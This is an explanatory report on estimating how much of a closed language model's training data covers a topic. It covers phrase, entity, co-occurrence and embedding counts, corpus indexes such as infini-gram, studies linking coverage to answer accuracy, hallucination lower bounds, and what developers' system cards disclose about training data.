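# Estimating how well a closed AI model's training data covers a topic

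## What does it mean for training data to cover a topic?

Training-data coverage is the amount of material on a topic in the text a language model learned from. Models get most of their facts from this text. A topic may appear in millions of documents or only a handful, and models tend to answer questions about rarely covered topics less reliably. Someone who knew a topic's coverage could therefore try to use it to estimate the probability that an answer is right, which is a coverage-based confidence estimate. For most leading models, only the developer could compute one, because only the developer has the data.

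### The training corpus, and who can read it

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, the model studied in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto". During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that follows in the text gets a higher probability. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives the example of "the cat sat on the". "Mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable continuations, and a well-trained model should spread its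 probability over them.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, show it pairs of better and worse replies, and reward it for solving tasks. The border between pretraining and post-training is blurry. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model of that name, lists a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long documents between the main pretraining run and the fine-tuning. Midtraining data often come from one domain, such as code or mathematics, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). So a topic that is rare in the web text may still be covered heavily at a later stage. The training corpus is the data from all these stages, so a count over the pretraining text alone gives only a minimum.

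What the developer releases determines who can do the counting. The developer of a closed model withholds both the weights and the training corpus. Users send text to a service and get text back, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that several models and processing steps may come between the two. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the label implies nothing about the data, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes. A fully open model comes with its weights and its training corpus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one whose developers identify the exact version of every dataset they used, all of them public. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, released with its data mixture, which is the share of training tokens that each source contributed.

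Models like these are a minority even among downloadable models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 selected releases and classed 27 as open weights and 14 as open source or reproducible. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) records that the Open Source Initiative's definition accepts "sufficiently detailed data information" in place of the data themselves, so a model can qualify as open source without releasing data in which someone could count mentions of Dante.

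### Four ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure is a phrase count, the number of times an exact string of words appears in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues counted phrases in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. One of their example questions is which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on Feb 21, 1848. In total across the parts of the corpus they list, "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times, "for the Communist" about 56,000 times and "Manifesto" about 1.6 million times. The highest count is roughly 350 times the lowest, so anyone who reports a phrase count has to say which phrase they chose and why.

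Names make it worse. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the Buffalo Bills may go on for pages about "the Bills" or just "the team". The obvious repair is to search for every known alias as well. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tried it and got worse results than with the main name alone, because the aliases brought in more noise than they recovered. When they retrieved many passages per name, only 27% of the hits from a search that used aliases and ignored capital letters really concerned the right thing. A case-sensitive search for the main name managed 84%. (Another language model did the judging, so the percentages carry its errors.)

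Gottesman and colleagues' own method kept at least 97% precision. It produces an entity count, which is the number of passages that mention a particular person, place, team or work (an entity) under any name. The method combines Wikipedia editors' hyperlinks, a program that matches each name to the entry that best fits its context, and a second program that links "he" or "the team" to a name earlier in the document. Processing the English Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end graphics processors, and its 3.6 billion tokens equal only about 0.09% of the OLMo 2 model's training data. Most web text also lacks hyperlinks like Wikipedia's, which were the most valuable of the three sources.

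Programs that link names to entities also do badly on obscure ones. In *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), one of the best available tools found only about 15% of the little-known entities. The figure is probably higher for clean modern text, because historical documents have scanning errors and little context. Still, the count is least reliable for thinly covered entities, where a coverage estimate would be most useful. Many topics also aren't entities. Zhang and colleagues mention the question of who said "I think, therefore I am", for which the material to look for is the sentence itself.

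A corpus may mention Dante many times without ever giving his birthplace. A co-occurrence count addresses this by counting the passages that mention two things together. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the documents that contain both Dante and Florence. They relied on earlier work showing that text that mentions a subject and an object together often states the relation between them.

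A document that mentions both things often answers the question, but not always. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 question-and-answer pairs and read one of the counted documents for each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% mentioned both things but said nothing useful about the question. For example, a page can name the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930.

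A narrower window should reduce such accidents. Kandpal and colleagues counted whole documents, and Gottesman and colleagues counted shorter chunks. *Under the Influence* (2026) collected single sentences in which both entities appear, after resolving aliases and demonyms (such as "Polish" for Poland). Narrow windows miss cases where the name is in one sentence and the fact is in the next. Small corpora also contain few co-occurrences for many facts. In *Under the Influence*, only 601 of 7,731 benchmark facts had more than ten.

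A more awkward drawback of using co-occurrence to estimate confidence is that it requires the answer. Researchers have the answers to their test questions, but someone asking a new question can only count how often Dante appears alongside whatever city the model named. This count measures support for the model's reply, and it will also be high when the reply is a common mistake.

The remaining measure drops names altogether and looks for passages that resemble the question. It depends on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred of them, that a neural network computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can treat each list as a point in space and ask how crowded the training corpus is around the question. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, used a standard statistical formula for this:

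density(q) = (1/n) × Σ K(xᵢ, q)

Here q is the embedding of the question, the xᵢ are the embeddings of the n segments of the corpus, and K is a function that is large when two points are close together and shrinks towards zero as they move apart. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly K shrinks.

Density can detect paraphrases that a phrase count would miss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took 1,000 test questions and mixed reworded versions into the text on which they fine-tuned a model. The density around those questions rose, and the rise was much clearer when they also added an exact copy. But the result depends on the choice of K, the bandwidth, which neighbours enter the sum and probably the length of the segments. With about 3.5 billion segments, they could not compare every question with every segment, so they combined the 1,000 nearest with a random sample of 10,000. For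 text drawn from the corpus itself, the model more easily predicted text that had higher density among the nearest segments. Density against the random sample had a weak correlation in the opposite direction. Their explanation is that a point fairly close to a random sample of segments is not especially close to any particular ones. Density also does not distinguish true statements from false ones. A sentence that says Dante was born in Ravenna would be near one that says he was born in Florence.

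Duplicates complicate all of these measures. If 500 websites carry the same press release, a phrase count rises by 500. The copies matter because models memorise repeated text more readily, but together they contain only one document's worth of facts. Developers may also train on the same text several times. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of their models on one, two, four and six passes over the same Wikipedia text, which raised the number of training tokens from 3.6 billion to 21.6 billion without changing any count in the corpus. Measuring a model's actual exposure therefore requires the data mixture with repetitions included.

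Counts are also hard to interpret when the data includes several languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often facts occurred in 12 languages. The Chinese characters for France and Paris hardly ever occur in other languages' text, so a count of them mostly reflects Chinese text. But "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so those two languages share one count. The model they studied also got some facts right that were rare in the language of the question, mostly when the English version was common. A count in one language can therefore understate what the model has to draw on, but a count over all languages overstates it, because this transfer between languages was limited and worked mainly for relations that involve names.

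### How a corpus index counts a phrase

Reading a trillion tokens from start to finish for every question would take far too long. A corpus index is a data structure that returns the count of any phrase within moments. The best-known example is infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built around a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. To build the array, a program lists every suffix in alphabetical order and stores only the position at which each one starts. Their toy text is the string "aabaca", with six suffixes:

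| Rank in alphabetical order | Suffix | Starts at position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Each occurrence of "a" in the text starts a suffix that begins with "a". Alphabetical order puts these suffixes next to each other, in ranks 1 to 4, so the program only has to find the first and last to get the count, which is four. For "ac", the first and last are both rank 4, so the count is one. Because the list is sorted, the program can find each end quickly by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain that end, and repeating. For 1.4 trillion entries, this takes about 40 halvings.

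The real index works on tokens instead of letters. It uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. One large machine built it in about two days. A count then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The system also locates each match, so a researcher can read the documents, and it can search for documents that contain several phrases, which gives a rough co-occurrence count. It has the same problem with aliases.

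Storage has since become less of a problem. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text with an index 44% of the size of the text, whereas infini-gram's index is several times larger than the text. Counting is slower, taking under half a second for very short strings and up to 25 seconds for very long ones. Anyone who has the corpus can therefore count phrases on ordinary hardware after some days of preparation.

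### From counts to a probability

Suppose an evaluator has 600 questions with known answers and an index of the model's training corpus. The figures in this example are invented. She counts the passages on each question's topic, using the same rule each time, and sorts the questions by count into three bins of 200. Then she asks the model the questions and grades its answers.

| Passages on the topic | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
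|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Over 100,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Suppose an evaluator has a new question that nobody knows the answer to. The evaluator counts the passages on its topic and finds 40,000, which puts the question in the middle bin. The model's accuracy in that bin is 50%, so the evaluator estimates a 50% chance that its answer to the new question is right. With 700 passages, the estimate would have been 20%.

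The method needs both the counts and the known answers. Without the counts, she knows only that 300 of 600 answers were right, so she has to predict 50% for every new question, whatever its topic. Without the known answers, she can still find out that a topic has 40,000 passages, but she can't turn that count into a probability. No general conversion table exists, partly because larger models get more right at the same count, as Kandpal and colleagues found. The test questions also have to resemble the ones people will really ask, because accuracy on pub-quiz trivia is a poor guide to accuracy on drug doses.

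The bins are crude. The estimate jumps from 20% to 50% between 999 and 1,000 passages, which cannot be quite right, and a smooth curve fitted to the logarithm of the count would avoid this. The estimates are also uncertain because each bin contains a limited number of questions. With 200 questions in the middle bin, the 50% could be off by about 7 percentage points either way through chance alone, and with 20 questions, by about 22.

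Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The three bins match perfectly on the questions used to produce them, but that isn't evidence of calibration, so the evaluator has to test them on new questions. If the model correctly answers about 80 of 100 new questions in the top bin, the estimate is well calibrated there, but if it correctly answers only 55, the estimate is overconfident.

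Calibration is not enough by itself, because assigning 50% to all 600 questions would be perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't show which answers to doubt. AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The three-bin estimate reaches about 0.77, and the blanket 50% gets exactly 0.5.

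A coverage-based estimate has to compete with signals that need no corpus. The usual one is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. For a whole answer it is the sum over the tokens, each conditional on what came before, as *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) sets out:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenₜ | everything before it)

Zhang and colleagues divide the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. If a model gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the average log-probability would be about −0.34, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. A model may give a wrong answer a high probability, and a coverage estimate is useful only if it catches some of those cases.

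Evaluators, who test models before or after release, could use coverage estimates to decide where to test most thoroughly, since a benchmark full of well-covered topics will make a model look better than it is. Deployers, the firms and public bodies that build services on a model, could let it answer questions on well-covered topics and send other questions to a search engine or a member of staff. A regulator might want the estimates broken down by language or field, for instance before a hospital starts using a model in a language that makes up very little of the web.

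## Does coverage predict whether a model's answer is right?

Researchers with access to a model's training corpus have repeatedly found that the model is, on average, more accurate about things the corpus mentions more often. The number of mentions predicts whether a single answer is right much less well than it predicts average accuracy over thousands of answers. A model can be right twice as often on well-covered questions as on obscure ones, and the number of mentions can still be a poor guide to which answers in either group are wrong.

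### Accuracy on rare and common facts

The best-known measurement is from 2022, when Kandpal and colleagues tested three families of models, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and GPT-3, on two public collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model saw four solved examples and then had to answer from memory. Models tended to be right more often when more documents in their training data mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The trend was the same for GPT-3, although the team could only estimate its document counts because its developer, OpenAI, hasn't published the training data.

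Rare questions might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues measured how well human annotators did on Natural Questions. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and articles on rarer subjects are shorter. The result therefore shows that rare questions are easy to answer with the right page at hand, but not whether they are easy to answer from memory.

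Their second check is better evidence that coverage causes accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public web corpus. They took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on questions that had lost few, because the first model already did badly on those.

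The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which may explain some of the drop. The experiment also went from many documents to none, so it can't show how much accuracy a model would lose if 10,000 documents became 1,000.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of four designs, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on the same text, about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their test, BEAR, turns each fact into a list of statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by each of several cities, and treats the statement to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. For each fact, they counted the sentences in the training text that mention both the subject and the right answer. The models got 26% to 33% of facts right when there were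 fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% when there were 1,024 or more.

They also fitted a curve that converts a count into a probability:

P(right) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences and α measures how quickly a particular model learns from repetition. The slowest learner was a small model of the GPT-2 design, with an α of 0.084, and the fastest was a larger one of the Llama design, with 0.120. Putting those values into the formula gives:

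| Sentences with subject and answer | Small GPT-2 design | Larger Llama design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

This curve is the simplest coverage-based confidence estimate, and it underestimates accuracy on common facts. The larger Llama model got 85% right on facts with at least 1,024 sentences, but its curve doesn't reach 85% until about three million sentences.

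How well coverage predicts accuracy also depends on what is counted. Gottesman and colleagues compared several counts using their own one-billion-parameter model and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention either alone or the number of Wikipedia page views. Kandpal and colleagues had similarly found that, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the counts for the subject alone and the answer alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

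The better count requires knowing the right answer, so the curves above overstate how well the method would work for someone with a new question.

### Why equal counts can give unequal results

Gottesman and colleagues also tested their model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. It learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times between tests, and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Wording may be part of the reason. Among frequent facts, those the model got right were more likely to appear with both names spelled out, instead of as "he" or "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so this is only a correlation.

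Another difference is how many next words are plausible. Zucchet and colleagues measured this with the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It equals k when k words are equally likely to come next. They argue mathematically that storing a distribution over k words takes about k times as much of a model's capacity as storing a single certain word.

To test the idea, they generated artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained a small model on 100 million tokens of this text. Among word pairs that appeared equally often, the model's probabilities were further from the true values for pairs that more words could follow. The model systematically gave some probability to words that could not come next.

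They found the same pattern in OLMo 2, a fully open model, but the evidence is less direct. Nobody knows the true next-word probabilities for ordinary text, so they treated the 13-billion-parameter version's probabilities as correct and compared the 1-billion-parameter version's with them. They estimated how often each context occurred by counting similar contexts in a sample.

"Ambiguous" in this work means that many next words are acceptable, not that sources disagree. The study measured fit to a distribution rather than whether answers were right. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that one conversion from count to probability will work for all kinds of question, because a question about a birthplace has one correct continuation while a request to name a typical Florentine dish has many.

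### Questions that require reasoning

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that how well GPT-J-6B, a model released in 2021, multiplied a number varied with how often that number appeared in its training corpus, the Pile. A model that can multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often "23" appears in its corpus. They asked GPT-J-6B to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number appeared in the Pile.

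With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of the numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

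Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the gap. The most frequent numbers probably include round ones such as 10 and 20, which are easier to multiply. Their results on time units better show when counts matter. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. With two worked examples, the model got 77% right and the gap was 39 points. With eight, it got 99.6% right and the gap disappeared, although the corpus was the same. Once the model was applying the rule, how often it had seen each number no longer mattered, and a coverage-based estimate would have been too pessimistic about the less frequent numbers.

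These are old results on a small model, and two-digit multiplication is no longer a demanding test. But a high count can also make a wrong answer look well supported. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the OLMo 2 corpus mentions France about three times as often, so a model that picks the more familiar name will answer France.

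Picking the familiar name is a reasonable strategy for a model with no other information, because countries with more mentions tend to be larger. Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text with a small amount of artificial text that stated the right comparisons. With 0.1% artificial text, the models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country, then whichever country came first or last in the question, and finally the larger country.

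When the researchers selected ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the first stage became much weaker. This is causal evidence that mention counts produce the shortcut, although the selected text may also differ in subject matter. The evidence from larger models is only observational. At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Eight of those 15 asked for the smaller item, for which the familiar name is usually wrong.

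The 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions later learned to compare the countries' areas, but the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions never did. Even the small models that learned the task kept a trace of the shortcut at the end of training and were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. France and Brazil are both extremely well covered, so a count would suggest high confidence in the model's answer. An evaluator would do better to compare the two counts and be suspicious when the model chooses the more frequent name.

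Researchers have tested other kinds of reasoning about obscure subjects much less. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduced commonsense questions about little-known entities because earlier work had concentrated on whether models recall rare facts. A model might have learned the general principle such a question requires and still fail because it has learned nothing about the entity. In that case, the useful count would be of mentions of the entity, not of the principle.

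### Can counts catch a wrong answer?

All the results so far are averages, and average accuracy can vary a lot with coverage even if coverage is little help in predicting whether an individual answer is right. Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions with 25% accuracy and 100 well-covered ones with 55%, BLOOM's two figures. If an evaluator ranks the answers by coverage alone, the AUROC is only 0.66. Almost half of the well-covered answers are wrong, and coverage can't distinguish them from the right answers in the same group.

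Zhang and colleagues tested individual answers directly. They used the RedPajama-INCITE models, with three and seven billion parameters, and an index of RedPajama's 1.3 trillion tokens. The index left out the books for copyright reasons. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require answers from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. Their main results are for the larger model, and they counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly.

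The researchers counted how often the corpus contained phrases of one to five tokens from each question, shorter phrases from each answer, and the whole answer word for word. They also had another model, GPT-4o, pick out key phrases from the question, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". Besides average counts, they tried a score based on how often each phrase continued the same way in the corpus as in the question or answer.

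Question-side counts reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On CoQA they had no measurable relation to accuracy, which makes sense because the model can read the answer in the passage. On all three datasets, the log-probability of the model's answer predicted correctness better than any count did.

The count of the answer itself was less consistently related to correctness. Very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because they were stock phrases or formatting. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be real names, and those with higher counts were more likely to be right. On CoQA, the count of the exact answer was a strong signal of correctness, but it was noticeably weaker when Zhang and colleagues accepted approximate matches.

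They then asked whether counts add anything to log-probability. They trained small classifiers to separate right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%. A decision tree classifies its inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, limited here to three. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five random splits of the data.

| Question set | Log-probability, one cut-off | Log-probability, tree | Tree with average counts added |
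|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% ± 1.8 | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% ± 12.6 | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
| CoQA | 69.7% ± 1.2 | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

On TriviaQA, the gain of 0.8 points is much smaller than the spread. The gain on CoQA is 1.6 points and looks steadier. On NQ-Open, the gain is 8.5 points over a single cut-off on log-probability, which did better there than the tree and so reduces the apparent gain of 14 points. The cut-off's accuracy varied by 12.6 points between splits. With the other scoring method, based on how phrases continue, the NQ-Open tree's accuracy fell to 55.2%, with a spread of 14.1 points.

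The NQ-Open test sets also seem to have been very small. Every average Zhang and colleagues report for this part of the experiment matches a multiple of 1/165 after rounding, which is what five test sets of 33 questions would give. At that size, a single answer changes the score on a test set by about three percentage points.

The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, which the simpler ones did not, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. Some of the NQ-Open signal is an artefact. One branch of one tree caught 57 wrong outputs, and in all the printed examples from that branch, the model had written the label that introduces a question instead of answering. A simple formatting check would catch those without a trillion-token index.

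Counts still carry some information. On TriviaQA, the average score differed between questions the model got right and those it got wrong by more than chance would explain, although the two groups overlapped heavily. Zhang and colleagues counted exact phrases, which misses paraphrases, so counting entities might work better. Counting longer phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the corpus. For now, the direct evidence supports using counts as a small addition to log-probability.

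### A lower bound from facts seen once

Counts can also provide an estimate of how often a model has to be wrong, at least under certain assumptions. The starting point is the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for working out how much a sample has missed:

unseen mass ≈ facts seen exactly once / total mentions of facts

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of facts about a topic, and 1,500 of those facts appear only once. The estimated unseen mass is 1,500 / 10,000, or 15%, which means that about 15% of the mentions in new text from the same source would be of facts the corpus doesn't contain.

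This works because any of the 10,000 mentions could equally have arrived last. A mention picked at random has a 15% chance of being the only one of its fact, in which case the fact would have been new when it arrived. The next mention should be new about as often. This reasoning assumes that the mentions are independent draws from the same source, but web pages contain text copied from one another. If someone duplicated every document, no fact would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero, even though the corpus would contain no additional facts.

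*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) connects the unseen mass to hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements. A model is calibrated in this sense if, roughly, it generates statements about as often as they occur in the source of its training data. If 15% of the source's factual statements are absent from the corpus, then about 15% of the factual statements the model generates must also be absent from it. Nearly all of these will be false, because false unseen statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model has no basis for distinguishing them.

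*Innovation* (2026) restates the result for a perfectly calibrated model:

hallucination rate ≈ unseen mass, with an error of order K × n / |U|

In this formula, n is the size of the corpus, |U| is the number of possible statements absent from it, and K limits how many statements can be true. If n is 10,000, K is one million and there are a trillion unseen statements, the error is around one percentage point, so the example's 15% becomes a minimum of about 14%. With only ten billion unseen statements, the error is around 100% and the bound is useless. A further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts removes n from the error, which helps when the corpus is large.

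The more restrictive assumption is that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, given the training data. (A weaker version allows the likelihoods to differ by a fixed factor.) Birthdays nearly satisfy this assumption, because nothing else in the corpus is likely to reveal whether an obscure poet was born on 3 March or 4 March. Multiplication doesn't satisfy it, because a model can work out the answer to a multiplication problem it has never seen.

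The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A developer can get below it by training the model to decline to answer, since the model then no longer produces statements at the source's rates. And because the bound is an average over everything the model generates on the topic, it can't identify which statements are false.

The original result assumes ideal conditions, so errors in the training data add to the errors it predicts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which calls the share of facts seen once the singleton rate, treats false training text as a separate cause of error. A myth that appears on 5,000 websites doesn't add to the singleton rate but does raise coverage, so a coverage-based estimate of accuracy would rise along with the model's chance of repeating the myth. None of the studies above varied the share of passages that were false, so nobody can yet say how much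 to lower a passage count to account for false text.

Outsiders can't compute the bound for a closed model. They would need to know which facts appear exactly once in the training corpus, and they can't find that out by searching the public web, because the developer may have filtered out the only page that mentions a fact or added a licensed book that mentions it again.

### Larger models, post-training and retrieval

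Larger models retain more facts, but it isn't clear which facts benefit from the added size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion parameters to match humans on those questions. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate mainly shows how slowly accuracy improved. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, describes persistent failures on rare knowledge, although models have grown since that study.

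The two studies of small models found opposite effects of size. Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models did better on rare facts but not on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found clear gains on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and little change below that. The test format may explain some of the difference. BEAR, which Christoph and colleagues used, only requires a model to rank the right answer first in a list, and a model could do that even if it had learned a rare fact weakly. Their models also got 80% to 90% of the common facts right, which left little room to improve. Whichever result holds, the curve changes with model size, so an evaluator can't apply one from a small open model to a large one.

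Post-training is a bigger gap. Gottesman and colleagues' models had no post-training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to models with more sophisticated post-training. If a developer teaches a model to decline obscure questions, the obscure ones it still answers will probably be those it knows best. A curve fitted before post-training would then underestimate the model's accuracy on rare topics.

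Retrieval, finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt, weakens the link between coverage and accuracy much more directly. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically and the relation with coverage reversed. The models did best on the questions with the fewest documents, as the human annotators had. Accuracy also improved at every level of coverage with an ordinary search method that supplied three paragraphs. It improved most on questions with few documents, although the search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rarer facts. For a model with search, the coverage of the documents it can search may therefore matter more than the coverage of its training corpus. Tools such as calculators should have a similar effect on arithmetic, but none of these studies tested them.

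High coverage may even make retrieval less effective. Gottesman and colleagues put false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and checked whether the model would repeat them. It did so less often when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in training. This helps when the prompt is wrong, but it could also keep the model from using a correct update. If the corpus contains thousands of passages naming a former prime minister and the search returns a single passage naming the new one, the model could still give the former one's name, and a coverage-based estimate would rate that answer as safe.

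## What do developers keep secret about training data, and why does it block the estimate?

To estimate a closed model's accuracy from coverage, an outsider has to know roughly how often the model met a topic in training. That number depends on decisions that developers seldom publish, such as which sources they used and how much text they took from each. The expected number of mentions is a sum over the sources:

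E(t) = N × Σ w_s × r_s(t)

E(t) is the expected number of mentions of topic t, and N is the total number of training tokens. For each source s, w_s is the share of those tokens that come from s, and r_s(t) is the number of mentions of t per token in s after filtering. The shares w_s make up the data mixture.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens from two sources, the general web and a specialist archive of medical and biological texts. The archive is big enough that the developer never has to repeat any of it. The topic is a rare parasite, which comes up once per billion tokens in the web text and once per million in the archive. These figures are invented.

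| Archive's share of training tokens | Mentions from the web | Mentions from the archive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14,985 | 15,000 | about 30,000 |
| 5% | 14,250 | 750,000 | about 764,000 |

If each mention counts as one passage, the evaluator with 600 test questions and three bins would put 30,000 in her middle bin and 764,000 in her top one. Her estimate of the chance that an answer about the parasite is right would rise from 50% to 80%, although the two sources are the same in both cases. The total passes 100,000, the boundary between those bins, when the archive's share reaches about 0.57%. Even someone who knew N, both sources and both mention rates couldn't choose a bin without knowing whether the share was above or below 0.57%.

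### What each missing detail does to the count

If an outsider doesn't know about a source, their estimate omits every mention in it. Licensed material is likely to be missed because a publisher's archive may not be on the open web. An outsider who had never heard of the archive would count only web text and arrive at about 15,000 mentions, when the true figure might be 50 times higher.

Filtering changes the mention rates. Suppose a quality filter discards 90% of the web text but only half of the mentions of the parasite, because most of them are in carefully written articles. The web's rate rises from one to five mentions per billion tokens, and with the same total amount of training text, its contribution rises from 15,000 mentions to about 75,000. A filter aimed at dangerous biology could lower the rate instead. If it discarded 10% of the text and 90% of the mentions, the web would contribute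 fewer than 1,700 mentions.

Deduplication, the removal of copies, also lowers the count, while someone searching the web would still find every copy.

The number of passes matters because repetition raises E, the expected number of mentions, without adding information. An archive of 15 billion tokens supplies 0.1% of the training text in one pass. Training on it 50 times could raise its share to 5% and E to 764,000, but an index of the corpus would still contain only about 29,000 different mentions. An evaluator who fitted her bins to index counts therefore can't apply them directly to E.

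Synthetic data can have a similar effect. If a developer has another model rewrite every article in the archive ten times, the mentions multiply but the facts stay the same, apart from any errors the rewriting model introduces. Outsiders can't find the rewritten articles on the web, because the developer never published them.

Post-training data are harder to fit into the formula, which gives every token equal weight. Five thousand expert-written questions and answers about the parasite would add little to a count of 764,000, but they might affect the model's answers disproportionately because they resemble the questions users ask. Developers also choose which skills to train. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that any skill the model shows at cyber tasks probably comes from its general capabilities, not from targeted training. Outsiders have no comparable statement for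 most topics.

### What system cards disclose

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, mostly to report safety tests. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has one sentence about what the data were. According to that sentence, OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

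OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from less than five months earlier, has a fuller paragraph on training data. It lists publicly available internet text, information from third-party partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also mentions classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content. A reader could infer that private individuals and some dangerous subjects are rarer in the corpus than on the web, but not how much rarer.

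The Astra card's overview lists the composition of the pretraining data among the things OpenAI improved to make the model better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as its developer intends. The overview gives no details of how the composition changed.

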